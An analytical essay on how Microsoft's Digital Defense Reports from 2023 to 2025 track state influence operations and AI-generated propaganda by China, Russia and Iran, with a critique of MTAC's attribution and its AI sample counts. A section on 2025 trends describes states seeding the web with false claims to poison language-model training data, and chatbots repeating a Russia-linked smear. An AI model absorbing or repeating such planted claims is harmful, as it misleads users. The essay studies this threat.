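# Influence operations and AI in the Microsoft Digital Defense Reports, 2023 to 2025

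## How Microsoft tracks influence operations and reports on them

Each autumn, Microsoft publishes the Microsoft Digital Defense Report, a review of cyber threats over its previous financial year (July to June). Most of the report covers computer security, including ransomware, phishing, stolen passwords and espionage by states. A smaller part covers propaganda, particularly covert campaigns by Russia, China, Iran and others to sway people abroad. That part includes Microsoft's findings on how those states use AI-generated content.

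A software company has reason to track foreign propaganda because the governments that spread it often break into computers as part of the same campaign. Microsoft's *Escalating Cyber Threats Demand Stronger Global Defense and Cooperation* (2024), the post that launched that year's edition, lists influence alongside espionage and destruction among the purposes of state cyber operations. For example, Microsoft (2023) describes how Iranian state hackers attacked the Albanian government in July and September 2022. As part of the same operation, an online persona named Homeland Justice then ran a messaging campaign that called on Albania to stop sheltering an Iranian dissident group, and it was still leaking officials' emails in May 2023.

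### What counts as an influence operation

The 2023 edition defines an influence operation as a manipulative information campaign, online or offline, intended to shift the "perceptions, behaviors, or decisions" of a target audience in the interest of a group or nation. The definition is based on intent, so a campaign counts even if nobody reads it or its readers ignore it.

Microsoft also counts offline activity as part of an influence operation. In early 2023, someone put up fliers in Polish cities with a QR code that led to a document demanding the personal details of Ukrainian refugees. Mass emails carried the same document, and Microsoft treats the fliers and emails as one campaign.

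A cyber-enabled influence operation combines hacking with messaging and amplification. In January 2023, for example, a persona calling itself Holy Souls offered to sell what it said were the names and addresses of 230,000 customers of *Charlie Hebdo*, the French satirical magazine. Microsoft links the persona to an Iranian state group and thinks the motive was probably revenge for cartoons of Iran's supreme leader.

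### The team and its neighbour

The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) handles Microsoft's work on influence operations. According to the team's page, it tracks state actors and their influence campaigns, as well as the malicious use of AI. A separate team, the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center (MSTIC), hunts for network intrusions. When an operation involves hacking, MTAC starts from MSTIC's technical findings and adds the geopolitical context.

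A timeline in the 2023 edition shows why it is useful to combine the two kinds of evidence. It follows seven victims of hacking that Microsoft attributes, or tentatively attributes, to Russian state groups. On 28 June 2022, one of these groups released data-wiping software on the first victim's network, and five days later a supposedly independent "hacktivist" outlet claimed access and leaked data. The second victim was attacked on 3 October, and the public claim came the same day. Noticing that the gap had shrunk requires both the dates of the attacks, which an intrusion team can supply, and the dates of the claims, which come from analysts who read propaganda channels.

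Microsoft tracks hacking and influence operations using very different data. Microsoft (2025) reports that the company processes more than 100 trillion security signals a day. These come from devices, cloud services and sign-in systems, where hacking leaves traces but a fake news video on another company's social network leaves few. For its intrusion figures, the 2023 edition explains what the company counts. One data set, for example, consists of the warnings Microsoft sends to customers whom a state has targeted, tallied by organisation. The edition offers no such definition for influence operations, and several of its graphics on the subject simply credit MTAC "investigations". The signal count at the front of each report therefore gives little indication of how much propaganda Microsoft can see.

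### From scattered posts to a named actor

Microsoft explains MTAC's method in *5 things you need to know about tracking today’s nation-state threats*, a short article that the 2025 edition refers readers to.

MTAC analysts start by grouping related activities into "actors", so an actor is a collection of activities, not an individual. They identify one when they see activities that share techniques and infrastructure (social media accounts, websites, blogs) and direct a consistent message at a specific audience.

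For example, the 2023 edition reports that Microsoft found more than 50 Chinese-language news websites that posed as independent outlets and were aimed at Chinese communities around the world. They often republished the same state media articles, and many claimed to be the original source. More than 30 of them used the same content management system, built by a subsidiary of China News Service, the media agency of a Communist Party department. Together with the site registrations, these facts are good evidence of a single network, though any one of them might be a coincidence.

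MTAC then works out who is behind the activity, a step known as attribution. It relies on what it calls "known knowns". Its analysts rarely meet an actor they have never seen before, because operators tend to keep using what works. Each operator has a distinct set of tactics, and an analyst who knows them can recognise them in new material. Microsoft says that during the 2024 American election, analysts could be "quite sure" within minutes who had made a piece of content.

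Microsoft judged with "moderate confidence" that "Stop Killing Donbass", a protest campaign in western Europe that began in September 2022, was a continuation of "Map of Truth", which had run there that summer. Both spread the message to Europeans that military aid to Ukraine helped Kyiv to kill civilians. Microsoft based its judgement on the campaigns' shared tactics and intended audiences, an overlap in the people involved, and ties to the same cluster of obscure websites.

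The reliability of this sort of attribution depends on which habits the analysts are matching. Shared software and overlapping personnel are hard to fake, but a video style or a favourite talking point is much easier to copy. A judgement made in minutes probably relies more on style, and Microsoft gives no error rate for these quick judgements. It also warns that attribution will get harder as AI blurs the line between campaigns with state links and merely opportunistic ones.

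Every MTAC analyst speaks at least one language besides English, and the team covers at least 16, because much of the evidence lies in idiom and context. Analysts also have to account for outsourcing, since many of the most persistent actors are private companies working for governments. Those governments often lack skills such as audience analysis and online marketing, and Microsoft thinks the contractors are often better at the job than their in-house predecessors. Outsourcing also adds a step to attribution, because an analyst who has identified the company still has to identify its client.

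Since April 2023, Microsoft has named the groups it tracks after weather. "Flood" marks an influence operation, while "Sandstorm" marks an Iranian state group, "Blizzard" a Russian one and "Typhoon" a Chinese one. Microsoft uses "Storm" with a four-digit number, as in Storm-1099, as a temporary label for a group whose origin or identity it cannot yet state with high confidence.

### Scale, stakes and stickiness

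After MTAC identifies an actor, it assesses how much that actor matters. Its analysts focus more on finding the activity with the most impact than on individual fake accounts or posts. They judge impact by three criteria.

Scale is how many people see the content and how many click on it. Stakes are high when content on a politically sensitive topic appears at a politically sensitive time and reaches an audience that relies on the information. Stickiness is how long the content lasts, how often it moves from one platform to another, and how often people rework and reshare it. MTAC treats scale as important only where there are stakes, so a very popular post on a trivial topic would not rank high.

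The 2025 edition words the same test slightly differently, as potential stakes, reach and persistence, and applies it to AI-generated content. Microsoft does not publish weights or thresholds for the three parts in either place, so an outsider could not work out a video's score.

None of the three parts measures whether anyone changed their mind. Clicks and reposts show attention, and stakes describe the situation in which the content appears. A false video that a million people watch, laugh at and share for a month could do well on scale and stickiness without persuading anyone. "Impact" in MTAC's sense is therefore closer to potential for harm than to harm done, and this applies wherever the term appears in the Digital Defense Reports.

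Even so, it is a better guide than volume. One Chinese campaign in the 2023 edition used more than 1,800 accounts against an NGO based in Spain, and posted on sites as unlikely as Rotten Tomatoes and Chess.com. Another Chinese effort consisted of some 230 state media employees posing as social media influencers, with a combined following of at least 103 million. By a count of accounts against staff, the first looks nearly eight times as big. Microsoft gives no audience figure for it at all. (The 103 million needs some care as well, since it counts a person who follows three of the influencers three times.)

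In its article on MTAC's method, Microsoft reports the team's estimate that about 5% of actors produce 95% of the impact. If that is right, the average actor in the top 5% has roughly 360 times the impact of the average actor in the remaining 95%.

This means the number of items can change by much more or much less than their total impact. Suppose, for example, that 100 actors each publish the same number of posts, with impact split as MTAC estimates. If the 95 minor actors doubled their output at the same impact per post, the number of posts would rise by 95% and total impact by 5%. If instead one of the five major actors shut down, the number of posts would fall by 1% and total impact by 19%.

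The example assumes that all actors publish equal amounts, which is surely wrong. The major actors may well publish most of the material, in which case counts would track impact more closely. MTAC's estimate concerns actors, and the article does not break it down by item or give a period or any underlying data. Since impact is a matter of judgement, the 95% is too. The figure is best read as an experienced team's view that the field is very lopsided, which is enough to make a bare count of posts, videos or images a poor measure of danger.

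### Three editions, and less room in each

| Edition | Published | Period covered | Main pages on influence operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | October 2023 | July 2022 to June 2023 | No separate chapter: an overview on page 53, then parts of the sections on Russia (57–59), China (63–64) and Iran (67–69) |
| 2024 | 15 October 2024 | July 2023 to June 2024 | Elections (24–25) and AI (91–93) |
| 2025 | October 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 | A single page (49) |

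The 2024 edition came out three weeks before the American presidential election, but its reporting year had ended in June, so the election falls within the period that the 2025 edition covers.

The table also shows that coverage of influence operations shrank from about nine pages to five to one. The subject was even more prominent in the 2022 edition. Microsoft's web page for that edition lists "Cyber Influence Operations" as one of the report's critical focus areas, at the same level as cybercrime and state threats.

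The drop in page count reflects editors' choices and does not show that propaganda declined. The single page in the 2025 report is about rapid growth in AI content. MTAC also publishes elsewhere. Microsoft lists 13 separate reports on the team's page, about half of them on the 2024 elections, and these often give more detail on individual campaigns.

Because the coverage has shrunk, readers of the annual report can check less of it. The 2023 edition names and dates campaigns, and gives the number of accounts or websites they used and the languages they used them in. The 2025 page describes tactics and trends but doesn't name any campaigns.

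### Observer and seller

Microsoft sells protection against many of the threats it describes, and this is plain in the reports. In the introduction to the 2023 edition, Tom Burt, then the vice president in charge of customer security, urged readers to move critical computing to the cloud faster, a service Microsoft sells. The advice that follows one account of Chinese hacking recommends Microsoft Authenticator. On the web page for the 2022 edition, the summary of state threats appears below a long menu of security products and a link to a free trial.

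Microsoft also sells AI, both as a defensive tool and as a general service, which gives it conflicting interests when it reports on AI threats. Alarm about attackers' use of AI helps it sell AI to defenders, and one of the main takeaways of the 2025 edition is that "AI-powered defense is essential". But too much alarm about AI-generated content would reflect badly on a company that sells the means of generating it. The 2025 edition also recounts how a criminal ring used stolen access keys to get into several companies' AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, and made thousands of abusive images.

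Microsoft's definition of an influence operation would fit a campaign by any government, but the state threats chapter of the 2023 edition has sections on Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Palestinian groups, and none on the United States or its allies. The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center describes democratic governments as its partners. Its reports are evidence about what those governments' adversaries do, but they cannot show who runs the most influence operations worldwide.

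Some of Microsoft's findings have outside support. An American social media company had already disrupted the Storm-1099 network, which Microsoft connects to "Map of Truth", in September 2022. Outsiders can test a finding of that kind because the accounts and websites were on platforms run by others. Microsoft's judgements of impact are much harder for them to test, because Microsoft makes these by its own criteria from material that only it holds.

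## What the 2023 and 2024 reports said about AI-generated content

The 2023 edition has about nine pages on influence operations, and five sentences in those pages are about AI-generated content. Two are in the general overview and three are about China. The pages on Russia and Iran do not mention AI-generated content.

Microsoft mostly reported what it had seen that year. In the overview, it said that some actors had "increasingly employed AI-generated content" in operations against democracies. State campaigns had long used AI-generated profile pictures, but the "more striking multimedia content" that better tools made possible was new. Microsoft's only forecast was that this trend would persist as the tools became more widely available.

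In his introduction to the 2023 report, Tom Burt predicted that attackers would use AI to refine phishing messages and develop malware, but did not mention propaganda. However, in the post launching the report, Microsoft said attackers were already using AI for phishing and to improve influence operations with "synthetic imagery". Microsoft (2023) left AI-generated content out of the executive summary's page on state threats, which suggests the company still saw it as a side issue.

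### The 2023 findings on China, Russia and Iran

The Chinese material was part of a campaign on politically divisive topics in the United States. Microsoft thought its makers most likely used diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. The pictures had the usual flaws of the time, such as distorted faces and hands with more than five fingers, but people often reposted them. Microsoft said the images drew more engagement than the comics, drawings, collages and stock photos it had seen before.

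This is the closest the 2023 edition comes to saying that AI made propaganda work better, and the evidence is weak. Microsoft gives no engagement figures for the AI images or for the older ones. Before the 2022 midterm elections, some of the Chinese operators' accounts had also begun to pose as conservative or liberal American voters and to answer comments from people who were probably real. An account that interacts with people may well get more reposts whatever images it uses.

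The Russian and Iranian campaigns in the 2023 edition relied on older methods. The campaign behind the Polish fliers, for example, used forged documents to suggest that governments might send Ukrainian refugees home by force, or conscript Europeans to fight in the war. It mainly targeted Poland, Latvia and Lithuania. Belarusian state television and fake accounts posing as Lithuanians helped spread the message.

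Iranian groups used a method that took little effort to repeat. They carried out a simple cyberattack, which often needed little or no access to the victim's network, and then amplified it with a messaging campaign. Iran also supported sympathetic outlets abroad, including Al-Mayadeen, a Lebanese news outlet. Al-Mayadeen says independent businessmen fund it, but Microsoft reports that it has close leadership and business ties to Iranian and Hezbollah figures.

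Microsoft's analysts chose to describe Russia and Iran using forged documents, stolen data and friendly journalists, none of which requires AI. Both countries may also have been using AI in ways that Microsoft missed or left out.

### Ratings, not counts

By the 2024 edition, Microsoft devoted three pages to AI. It summarised its findings in a table that rates how much China, Russia and Iran used AI for text, for images, and for audio or video. It rated China and Russia "high" for images and for audio or video. Iran, which the table groups with its proxies, got "low" or "medium/low" in all three categories.

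These ratings are analysts' judgements. In its launch post for the edition, Microsoft describes them as low, medium or high "usage" without specifying how many images count as "high", so China's "high" could stand for ten times as much material as Russia's.

The ratings also don't show differences that Microsoft describes elsewhere. According to the launch post, actors linked to China favour AI-generated images, while those linked to Russia focus on audio, yet the table gives the two countries the same ratings for images and audio. MTAC's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (April 2024) said that China differed from Russia in its increasing use of AI in election campaigns. Russia may have caught up by the end of the reporting year in June, or the April comparison may have held only for elections, while the table covers all influence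 operations.

A state's use of AI also doesn't reliably indicate how active it is. The launch post names Iran and Russia as the most active in trying to influence the 2024 American election, but Iran has the lowest ratings in the table.

### China: Taizi Flood and the Taiwanese election

The main Chinese actor in the 2024 edition is Taizi Flood. Microsoft previously called it Storm-1376, and other researchers call it Spamouflage or Dragonbridge. The edition reports that Taizi Flood operated across more than 175 websites and 58 languages. It published AI-generated images of the August 2023 wildfires on Maui, Hawaii, and of protests on university campuses.

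The numbers of websites and languages measure the network's size, not how much of its output was AI-generated. Chinese campaigns were already publishing in many languages before Microsoft said much about AI. In February 2023, for example, one campaign posted identical articles about the Nord Stream pipeline explosions in languages from Croatian to Uyghur.

The best documented case is Taiwan's presidential and legislative election of 13 January 2024. Microsoft said in *Same targets, new playbooks*, its April 2024 report on East Asia, that it had never before seen a state use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. On election day, Storm-1376 posted audio clips of Terry Gou that Microsoft suspected were AI-generated. Gou, who owns the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, had dropped out of the presidential race in November. According to CyberScoop's *Chinese hackers turn to AI to meddle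 in elections*, the voice in the recording endorsed another candidate, and Gou denied that it was authentic.

The main target was Lai Ching-te, the candidate of the ruling pro-independence party. AI-generated memes accused Lai and his party of corruption. In AI-manipulated videos, a woman claimed that Lai had several mistresses and illegitimate children. The operators made some of their clips with CapCut, an editing tool owned by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

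Lai won, but nobody knows what his margin would have been without the campaign. The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, judged that Chinese influence operations had probably had minimal impact on the integrity of the results. It gave most of the credit to Taiwan's civil society and some to the government, which had warned the public about interference.

At least part of the campaign may have failed simply because it reached few people. The same network used AI-generated news anchors to promote a hostile "secret history" of Tsai Ing-wen, the outgoing president. Tech Policy Press' *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing With AI* quotes an analysis that found "practically no engagement from organic users", meaning real people, with this effort. If so, it did little to test the resilience of Taiwanese voters. The failure would then be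 better evidence of the network's poor distribution than of how convincing its videos were, and a better-connected actor might do more with the same tools.

Under the heading "AI surges (but fails to sway)", Microsoft wrote in its April report that China-linked actors were using AI content more often and in greater volume. Microsoft also warned that China's experiments "may prove effective down the line" (Taipei Times, 2024).

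### Russia: borrowed voices

The main Russian examples in the 2024 edition involve audio. The threat actor Storm-1679 used imitations of Tom Cruise's and Elon Musk's voices as narration. Faking a narrator is much easier than faking a person on screen because the voice does not have to match lip movements.

Many of the Russian operations in this period had no obvious need for AI. In April 2024, Microsoft was tracking at least 70 sets of Russian activity that spread messages about Ukraine. One group, Storm-1516, relied on hiding the source of its stories. It typically began with a video in which someone posed as a whistleblower or citizen journalist, which required only an actor and a script. A network of apparently unconnected websites then covered the claim as news, and Russian officials, expatriates and sympathisers passed it on. After days or weeks, Americans were repeating the story, probably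 without knowing where it came from.

The 2024 edition also discusses two well-known fakes whose origin Microsoft called unclear. One was a false news report presented as the work of the broadcaster France 24. The other was an audio recording that surfaced before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023. It supposedly featured the politician Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová. (MTAC's April report mistakenly calls the election presidential.)

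The Slovak recording came months before the Taiwanese election, which Microsoft described as the first where it had seen a state use AI content, so the company cannot have counted the recording as a state operation. The recording is also the only example MTAC names when it argues that fake audio is convincing. It is some evidence that fake audio can convince people, but it does not show that Russia or any other government has convinced people with it.

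### Iran: a hijacked broadcast and reworded news

In one of the edition's Iranian cases, operators hijacked streaming television channels and broadcast a news report with an anchor who was probably AI-generated. The hacking mattered more to this cyber-enabled influence operation than the anchor did, because a human presenter could have read the same script. Taking over the channels gave the operators an audience that had already tuned in, which the AI anchors in Taiwan lacked.

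In the other case, Iranian operators of news websites stole articles from other publications and used AI to rephrase them. This presumably let them fill a site with little effort and made the copying harder to notice.

The case also shows a weakness in the ratings. Analysts can only rate the AI use they recognise, and a reworded article has no obvious sign of AI like the sixth finger that may appear in a bad AI image. They are therefore more likely to underestimate a state's use of AI in text than in pictures. Iran's low rating for text may be accurate, but it is probably the least certain of its three ratings.

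Even so, two other Iranian operations relied on real stolen data, which supports the view that AI was not central to the country's methods. During the 2020 American election, according to Microsoft, an Iranian group used voter details from a hacked registration database to create the false impression that someone had cast fraudulent ballots. In the year that the 2024 edition covers, Microsoft saw Iranian actors market data stolen from an Israeli dating website and offer to remove individual profiles for a fee.

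### Why fake audio did better than fake video

Before the 2024 elections, much of the public worry was about deepfake videos of politicians. MTAC's April report found that such videos had not yet caused mass deception. Analysts had logged incidents in which states used generative AI, but this content rarely reached many people on social media, and it deceived an audience in only a few cases.

Microsoft found that fake audio had "consistently been more impactful" than fake video and gave several reasons. The recordings needed to train a voice model are often easier to get, and a believable voice takes less money and computing power to produce than a believable video. Audio is also harder to debunk because listeners can check only the voice, while viewers of a deepfake video can notice odd details or recognise old footage.

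Microsoft also attributed much of audio's advantage to the setting in which people hear it. When a fake video of a world leader appears on a public platform, thousands of people see it and someone soon points out what is wrong. A person who hears a recording on the phone or in a private message has to judge it alone.

Another problem with a fully synthetic video is that any part of it can reveal that it is fake. MTAC found that operators did better when they added a little AI-generated content to mostly genuine material, such as a fake voice over real footage. This was also cheaper. Microsoft thought that fakes also worked better when they imitated people the audience did not know well, such as local election workers, or appeared during a crisis.

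These factors fit the Taiwanese case fairly well. The Gou recording was audio and appeared on election day. But the operators posted it publicly on YouTube and imitated a famous businessman who could deny it immediately.

The factors tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. The Slovak recording was audio, but its subjects were much less famous than Vladimir Putin, and it appeared during an election campaign. To separate the effect of sound from the other factors, researchers would have to play the same fake to similar audiences as audio and as video. MTAC's finding comes from watching real campaigns, and its report gives neither the number of incidents nor audience figures. Its log may also omit the most successful fakes, because people who believe a fake private call don't report it.

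The advantage of audio also reflected the technology available in early 2024. Microsoft warned that any sophisticated deepfake appearing before the American election in November would probably be made with a tool that was not yet on the market.

### A "limited effect"

The 2024 edition concluded that AI had so far had a "limited effect" on influence operations. In the launch post, Microsoft said more carefully that it had not observed AI content "being effective in swaying audiences".

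That describes what Microsoft observed, and MTAC's criteria for impact do not measure persuasion. If a fake recording persuaded 500 people who never reposted it, MTAC would probably never know.

The verdict is still reasonable, because content that hardly anyone sees cannot persuade many people. MTAC's evidence on reach is much stronger than its evidence on persuasion. According to Microsoft, fake news stories carrying a real news organisation's logo got several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic AI video its analysts had assessed. Influence actors had been making forgeries like these for a decade. The comparison is weaker evidence about audio or AI-assisted text, where a campaign might benefit from AI without any single item becoming popular.

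It also leaves out how much work the content took to make. Microsoft says in its online summary of the edition that states used AI to boost productivity as well as engagement. Iran's reworded articles may have saved their makers a good deal of work even if they persuaded nobody. So AI could become very useful to propagandists well before it made their propaganda more convincing.

The high ratings for China and Russia are therefore compatible with the verdict, since a state can use AI heavily with little result. Microsoft thought this had happened up to June 2024. The verdict does not cover the last months of the American election campaign, when Microsoft expected Russian and Iranian activity to accelerate.

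### The limits Microsoft proposed

The 2024 edition also asks governments to accept limits on their own covert use of AI in influence operations. In its summary, Microsoft calls international collaboration "crucial" for establishing norms. This goes further than the Tech Accord, the industry's February 2024 agreement on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Microsoft's commitments under the accord include detecting and responding to deceptive deepfakes, which mostly means acting after someone has made one, while limits on states would apply to the people who commission them.

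A rule against covert AI use would be narrow. It would presumably allow a state broadcaster to use an AI presenter openly. It would not cover covert campaigns that didn't use AI, including Storm-1516's staged whistleblowers and the forged news stories that outperformed AI video. On MTAC's evidence, the rule would have missed much of the most widely shared disinformation of the period. The case for it rests on what AI might do later, and states may be more willing to give up a tool before they depend on it.

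Enforcement would be harder still. In the launch post, Microsoft acknowledges that existing norms for cyberspace "lack meaningful consequence for their violation" and that state attacks have become more numerous and aggressive despite them. It wants governments to impose consequences that deter attackers. To do that for covert uses of AI, governments would first have to establish who made a fake, which Microsoft could not do for the Slovak recording.

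## The 2025 report: new tactics and the count of AI samples

Page 49 of the 2025 edition covers influence operations and is entirely about AI. It describes three tactics and a new type of actor, and has two charts. Microsoft sounds more alarmed than it did the year before, when its verdict was "limited effect". It now writes that combining AI with phishing, password theft and the recruitment of insiders has made operations "easier to scale, more effective, and harder to trace".

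The phrase "more effective" is the biggest departure from the 2024 report, and Microsoft gives no evidence for it on the page. The phrase may only mean that AI helps with hacking, since a better phishing message can get more clicks without making any propaganda more persuasive. The charts don't resolve this, because neither includes content made without AI for comparison.

### Copied news anchors

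"AI twinning" is Microsoft's term for using digital replicas of trusted news anchors to deliver a state's message. Broadcasters publish hours of footage of their anchors, so anyone who wants to copy one has plenty of material.

As far as Microsoft's account shows, the AI anchors in the Taiwanese campaign against Tsai Ing-wen were synthetic presenters, not twins of people the audience already trusted. A twin relies on a real person's reputation, much as a forged news story relies on a real organisation's logo. Microsoft had already found such forgeries more popular than fully synthetic video, so adding a familiar face to one might work well.

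Twinning has the drawbacks that Microsoft noted in 2024 for fully synthetic video and for fakes of familiar people. News anchors can also deny a fake more easily than most people because they can do so on their real programmes.

Microsoft names no anchor, broadcaster or country, so outsiders can't check how common twinning is or how many people it has fooled.

### Poisoned training data

Language models are trained on huge collections of text, much of it from the public web. A state that publishes the same false claim on many websites may get the claim into this training data, and models may then repeat it to people who have never visited those websites. Microsoft lists attempts at this "training data poisoning" among its new trends but does not say that any state has succeeded.

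Success would be hard to prove, because an investigator would have to show that the text was in a model's training data and that the model would have answered differently without it. AI companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom check either. MTAC's usual test of impact would help little, because a website meant for a model's training data needs no human readers and would score badly on reach.

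In a related case during the 2026 American midterm elections, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. It appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in the state. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video had links to Russia and was probably AI-generated, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims.

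The tools probably searched the web when people asked about Talarico and summarised what they found, rather than repeating claims learned from poisoned training data. The Council's article appeared on 2 November, so the tools had picked up the claims within two weeks, and companies usually take much longer than that to train and release a model. The difference affects the remedy, because a company can block a bad source from its search results fairly quickly, but a false claim that a model has learned may persist until the company retrains it.

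Drozdiak's *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (2026) reported that American officials and researchers also worried that foreign states could "groom" chatbots to influence AI-assisted searches. Drozdiak describes this as something states could try, and Microsoft had described it in a similar way a year earlier.

### Voice cloning and masking

Microsoft's "voice cloning and masking" category covers the use of AI audio and visual tools to impersonate people. An operator clones a voice by giving a model recordings of someone speaking and having it read new words in that voice. Microsoft doesn't define masking, but it probably means putting an artificial face or voice over a real performer.

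Microsoft says that these impersonations "skirt legal thresholds but challenge ethical norms", again without an example. It may mean something like a video narrated in a voice like a film star's, with no claim that the star took part. A platform that removes only clearly unlawful material would have little reason to remove such a video.

Voice imitation was already the main Russian example in the 2024 edition, although Microsoft introduces all three tactics as new. Microsoft may mean that the legal caution is new, or that operators now combine voices with faces more often.

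### AI-first actors

Microsoft calls the emergence of "AI-first actors", which prefer AI-generated content and tools to older methods, a "critical change". It says they are moving "from spectacle to saturation". They publish so much synthetic material that audiences stop reacting to it and detection systems can't keep up, rather than making one striking fake. Some appear to work semi-independently, repeating a state's messages while letting it deny involvement.

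Saturation could do harm even if nobody believes a particular item, by making people give up on checking what is true. Counts of views per item wouldn't measure this. Saturation could also fail, because AI makes publishing easier but doesn't make people pay attention, as the Taiwanese campaign's AI anchors showed. Microsoft explains what it thinks these actors are trying to do, but offers no data on whether audiences have become desensitised.

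OpenAI disclosed two possible examples in October 2026. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers a Russian operation called "Dark Clark", which involved a supposed research platform, and an Iranian one called "Bogus Bylines", which planted articles and posted comments in bulk. The operations used false journalists and a think tank as cover.

The mass commenting fits Microsoft's idea of saturation well. Planting articles is closer to an older method because it relies on the credibility of their publishers. An analyst would need to know how much work each group did without AI to decide whether it was AI-first, but OpenAI mainly sees the work done with its own models.

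### What the chart counts

The more prominent of the two charts is titled "Rapid growth in assessed AI content samples attributed to nation-state adversaries". Its vertical axis shows the number of samples, from 0 to 250, and its horizontal axis shows the date of posting on a media platform, from January 2023 to July 2025.

Microsoft prints no values on the chart and doesn't explain how it made the count. The only source it credits is "Microsoft Threat Intelligence".

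Microsoft counted a piece of content only after finding it, judging that it was AI-generated and attributing it to a state. A change in any of these steps could raise or lower the count even if states posted as much AI content as before.

The most obvious problem is that the count could rise just because analysts examined more posts. In a made-up example, analysts examine 1,000 posts by state actors in one year and find AI content in 50 of them, then examine 4,500 the next year and find it in 225. The second count is 4.5 times the first, but the share of posts with AI content is 5% in both years. Microsoft doesn't say how many posts its analysts examined, or whether the number changed.

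The count could rise because better tools help analysts recognise more AI content, or fall because more convincing fakes go undetected. It also depends on how much AI content a sample must contain to be counted. A real photograph with an AI-edited background might or might not qualify.

Microsoft says attribution has also become harder. If analysts decided in 2025 to include semi-independent AI-first actors they would previously have left out, the count of AI samples would rise for that reason alone.

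The count also depends on what Microsoft treats as a sample, which could be an image, a recording, a video or an article. If an operator posts one fake video from 50 accounts, Microsoft might count one sample or 50. For actors who aim at saturation, that choice could affect the total more than anything the actors do.

The chart may also distort the trend because it uses the date of posting rather than discovery. Analysts who started looking harder in 2025 would have found some old posts but missed any that platforms had already deleted, making the counts for the early months too low. But they would also have had less time to find posts from the last few months, making those counts too low as well. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell which effect was larger.

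The count is almost certainly a small selection of what states published. Taizi Flood alone ran so many websites that even modest use of AI by a few such networks would soon produce more than the 250 samples at the top of the axis. A selection can still be useful, particularly if analysts chose the most important items, but readers would need to know how they chose and whether they used the same method throughout.

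### Monthly count or running total

It is also unclear whether each point on the line shows the number of samples posted that month or the total posted since the start of the chart, because the title and axis labels fit both.

An example with invented readings of 20, 50 and 225 shows why this matters:

| Invented reading | If it is a monthly count | If it is a running total |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023: 20 | 20 samples that month | 20 samples so far |
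| July 2024: 50 | 50 that month, 2.5 times the July before | 30 more in a year |
| July 2025: 225 | 225 that month, 4.5 times the July before | 175 more in a year |

Growth is steep on both readings, and slightly steeper if the figures are running totals, because the number of samples added in a year then rises almost sixfold, from 30 to 175.

If operators had posted the 175 samples evenly through the year, they would have posted about 15 a month. Mistaking the running total for a monthly count would put the figure for July 2025 at 225, overstating that month's activity about fifteenfold.

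The news agency AP treated the count as monthly when it reported "more than 200" instances for July 2025. Microsoft's own descriptions of the trend are less specific. The post that launched the edition, Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), says that the use of AI in influence operations picked up in the previous six months. On MTAC's page, Microsoft says it "surged" in the first half of 2025, and Microsoft's *MDDR 2025 Government Executive Summary* (2025) says states are continuing to "accelerate AI use". These descriptions fit either a rising monthly count or a running total that had begun to climb faster, so it remains unclear which one Microsoft was reporting.

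The reporting year ended in June 2025, but the chart's horizontal axis runs to July. If the July label marks the start of the month, the data may end with the reporting year. If Microsoft included posts from July, the last point lies outside the reporting year and might cover only part of the month. A partial month would hardly affect a running total, but a monthly figure based on it would mean little.

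### Scores for sophistication and impact

The other chart compares average sophistication and impact scores for China, Iran and Russia in July to December 2024 and January to June 2025. Both axes run from 0 to 10, but Microsoft again does not print the values. It bases the impact scores on MTAC's three-part test but does not say what makes content sophisticated.

This is more informative in principle than the "low", "medium" and "high" ratings of 2024, since it separates how well-made AI content is from how much it matters. If a state improved its fakes without reaching more people, only one score would rise on the chart.

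Averages are a poor way to track saturation, though. Suppose a state posts ten samples with an average impact of 6, then 100 with an average of 3 in the next half-year (these figures are also invented). Its average score halves, but the sum of its scores rises from 60 to 300. A large volume of weak material would therefore make a state look less dangerous on this chart and more dangerous on the chart of samples. Averages also hide the rare item that causes most of the harm, which is a serious drawback if impact is as lopsided as MTAC believes.

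Some of the averages may be based on few samples. If the running-total example above were correct, 175 samples divided among three countries and two half-years would give about 29 per average, and a single campaign could account for most of those 29.

### Evidence from outside Microsoft

The best check on the rise would be another organisation's count covering the same months with a consistent method. Research and journalism published before the 2026 midterms provide a looser check because they consist mostly of cases and expert judgements. In *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, Tisler (2026) writes that the threat reports of technology companies and independent monitors offer "a glimpse" of how foreign adversaries are changing their tactics, a description that also fits Microsoft's chart.

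These accounts make a real increase in AI use likely. Drozdiak reports, citing independent researchers and people familiar with US intelligence, that Russia, Iran and China were using AI tools to "turbocharge" disinformation before the midterms. The timing of the increase Microsoft saw also makes it less likely that it merely reflects more campaign activity overall. AI use accelerated in the first half of 2025, after the American election, when foreign campaigns might have slowed down. The war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 could explain part of a late jump, but not an increase over the whole six months.

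This evidence doesn't confirm how steep the rise was, but it does suggest that Microsoft's count misses some of the ways states use AI. According to Drozdiak, foreign actors have used ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to plan large propaganda campaigns. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said such tools could help them identify audiences to target. If an operator uses AI to choose an audience and then sends it a video made entirely by people, Microsoft has no AI-generated content to count. The chart could therefore exaggerate the growth in AI content and still understate how much states rely on AI.

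In October, Bond (2026) reported in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* that Kremlin-backed groups were renewing tactics they had used in previous elections. Microsoft wants policymakers to prepare for operations in which AI is "the core strategy". Bond's report fits poorly with that description, but AI could still be making the old tactics cheaper.

Microsoft called AI-assisted operations "more effective" in 2025. A year later, in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepted that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considered it an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

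### The 2026 edition

Microsoft published the next edition on 1 October 2026, according to *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026), its online article about the findings. That edition covers July 2025 to June 2026, so it could have extended the line by a year and explained the method.

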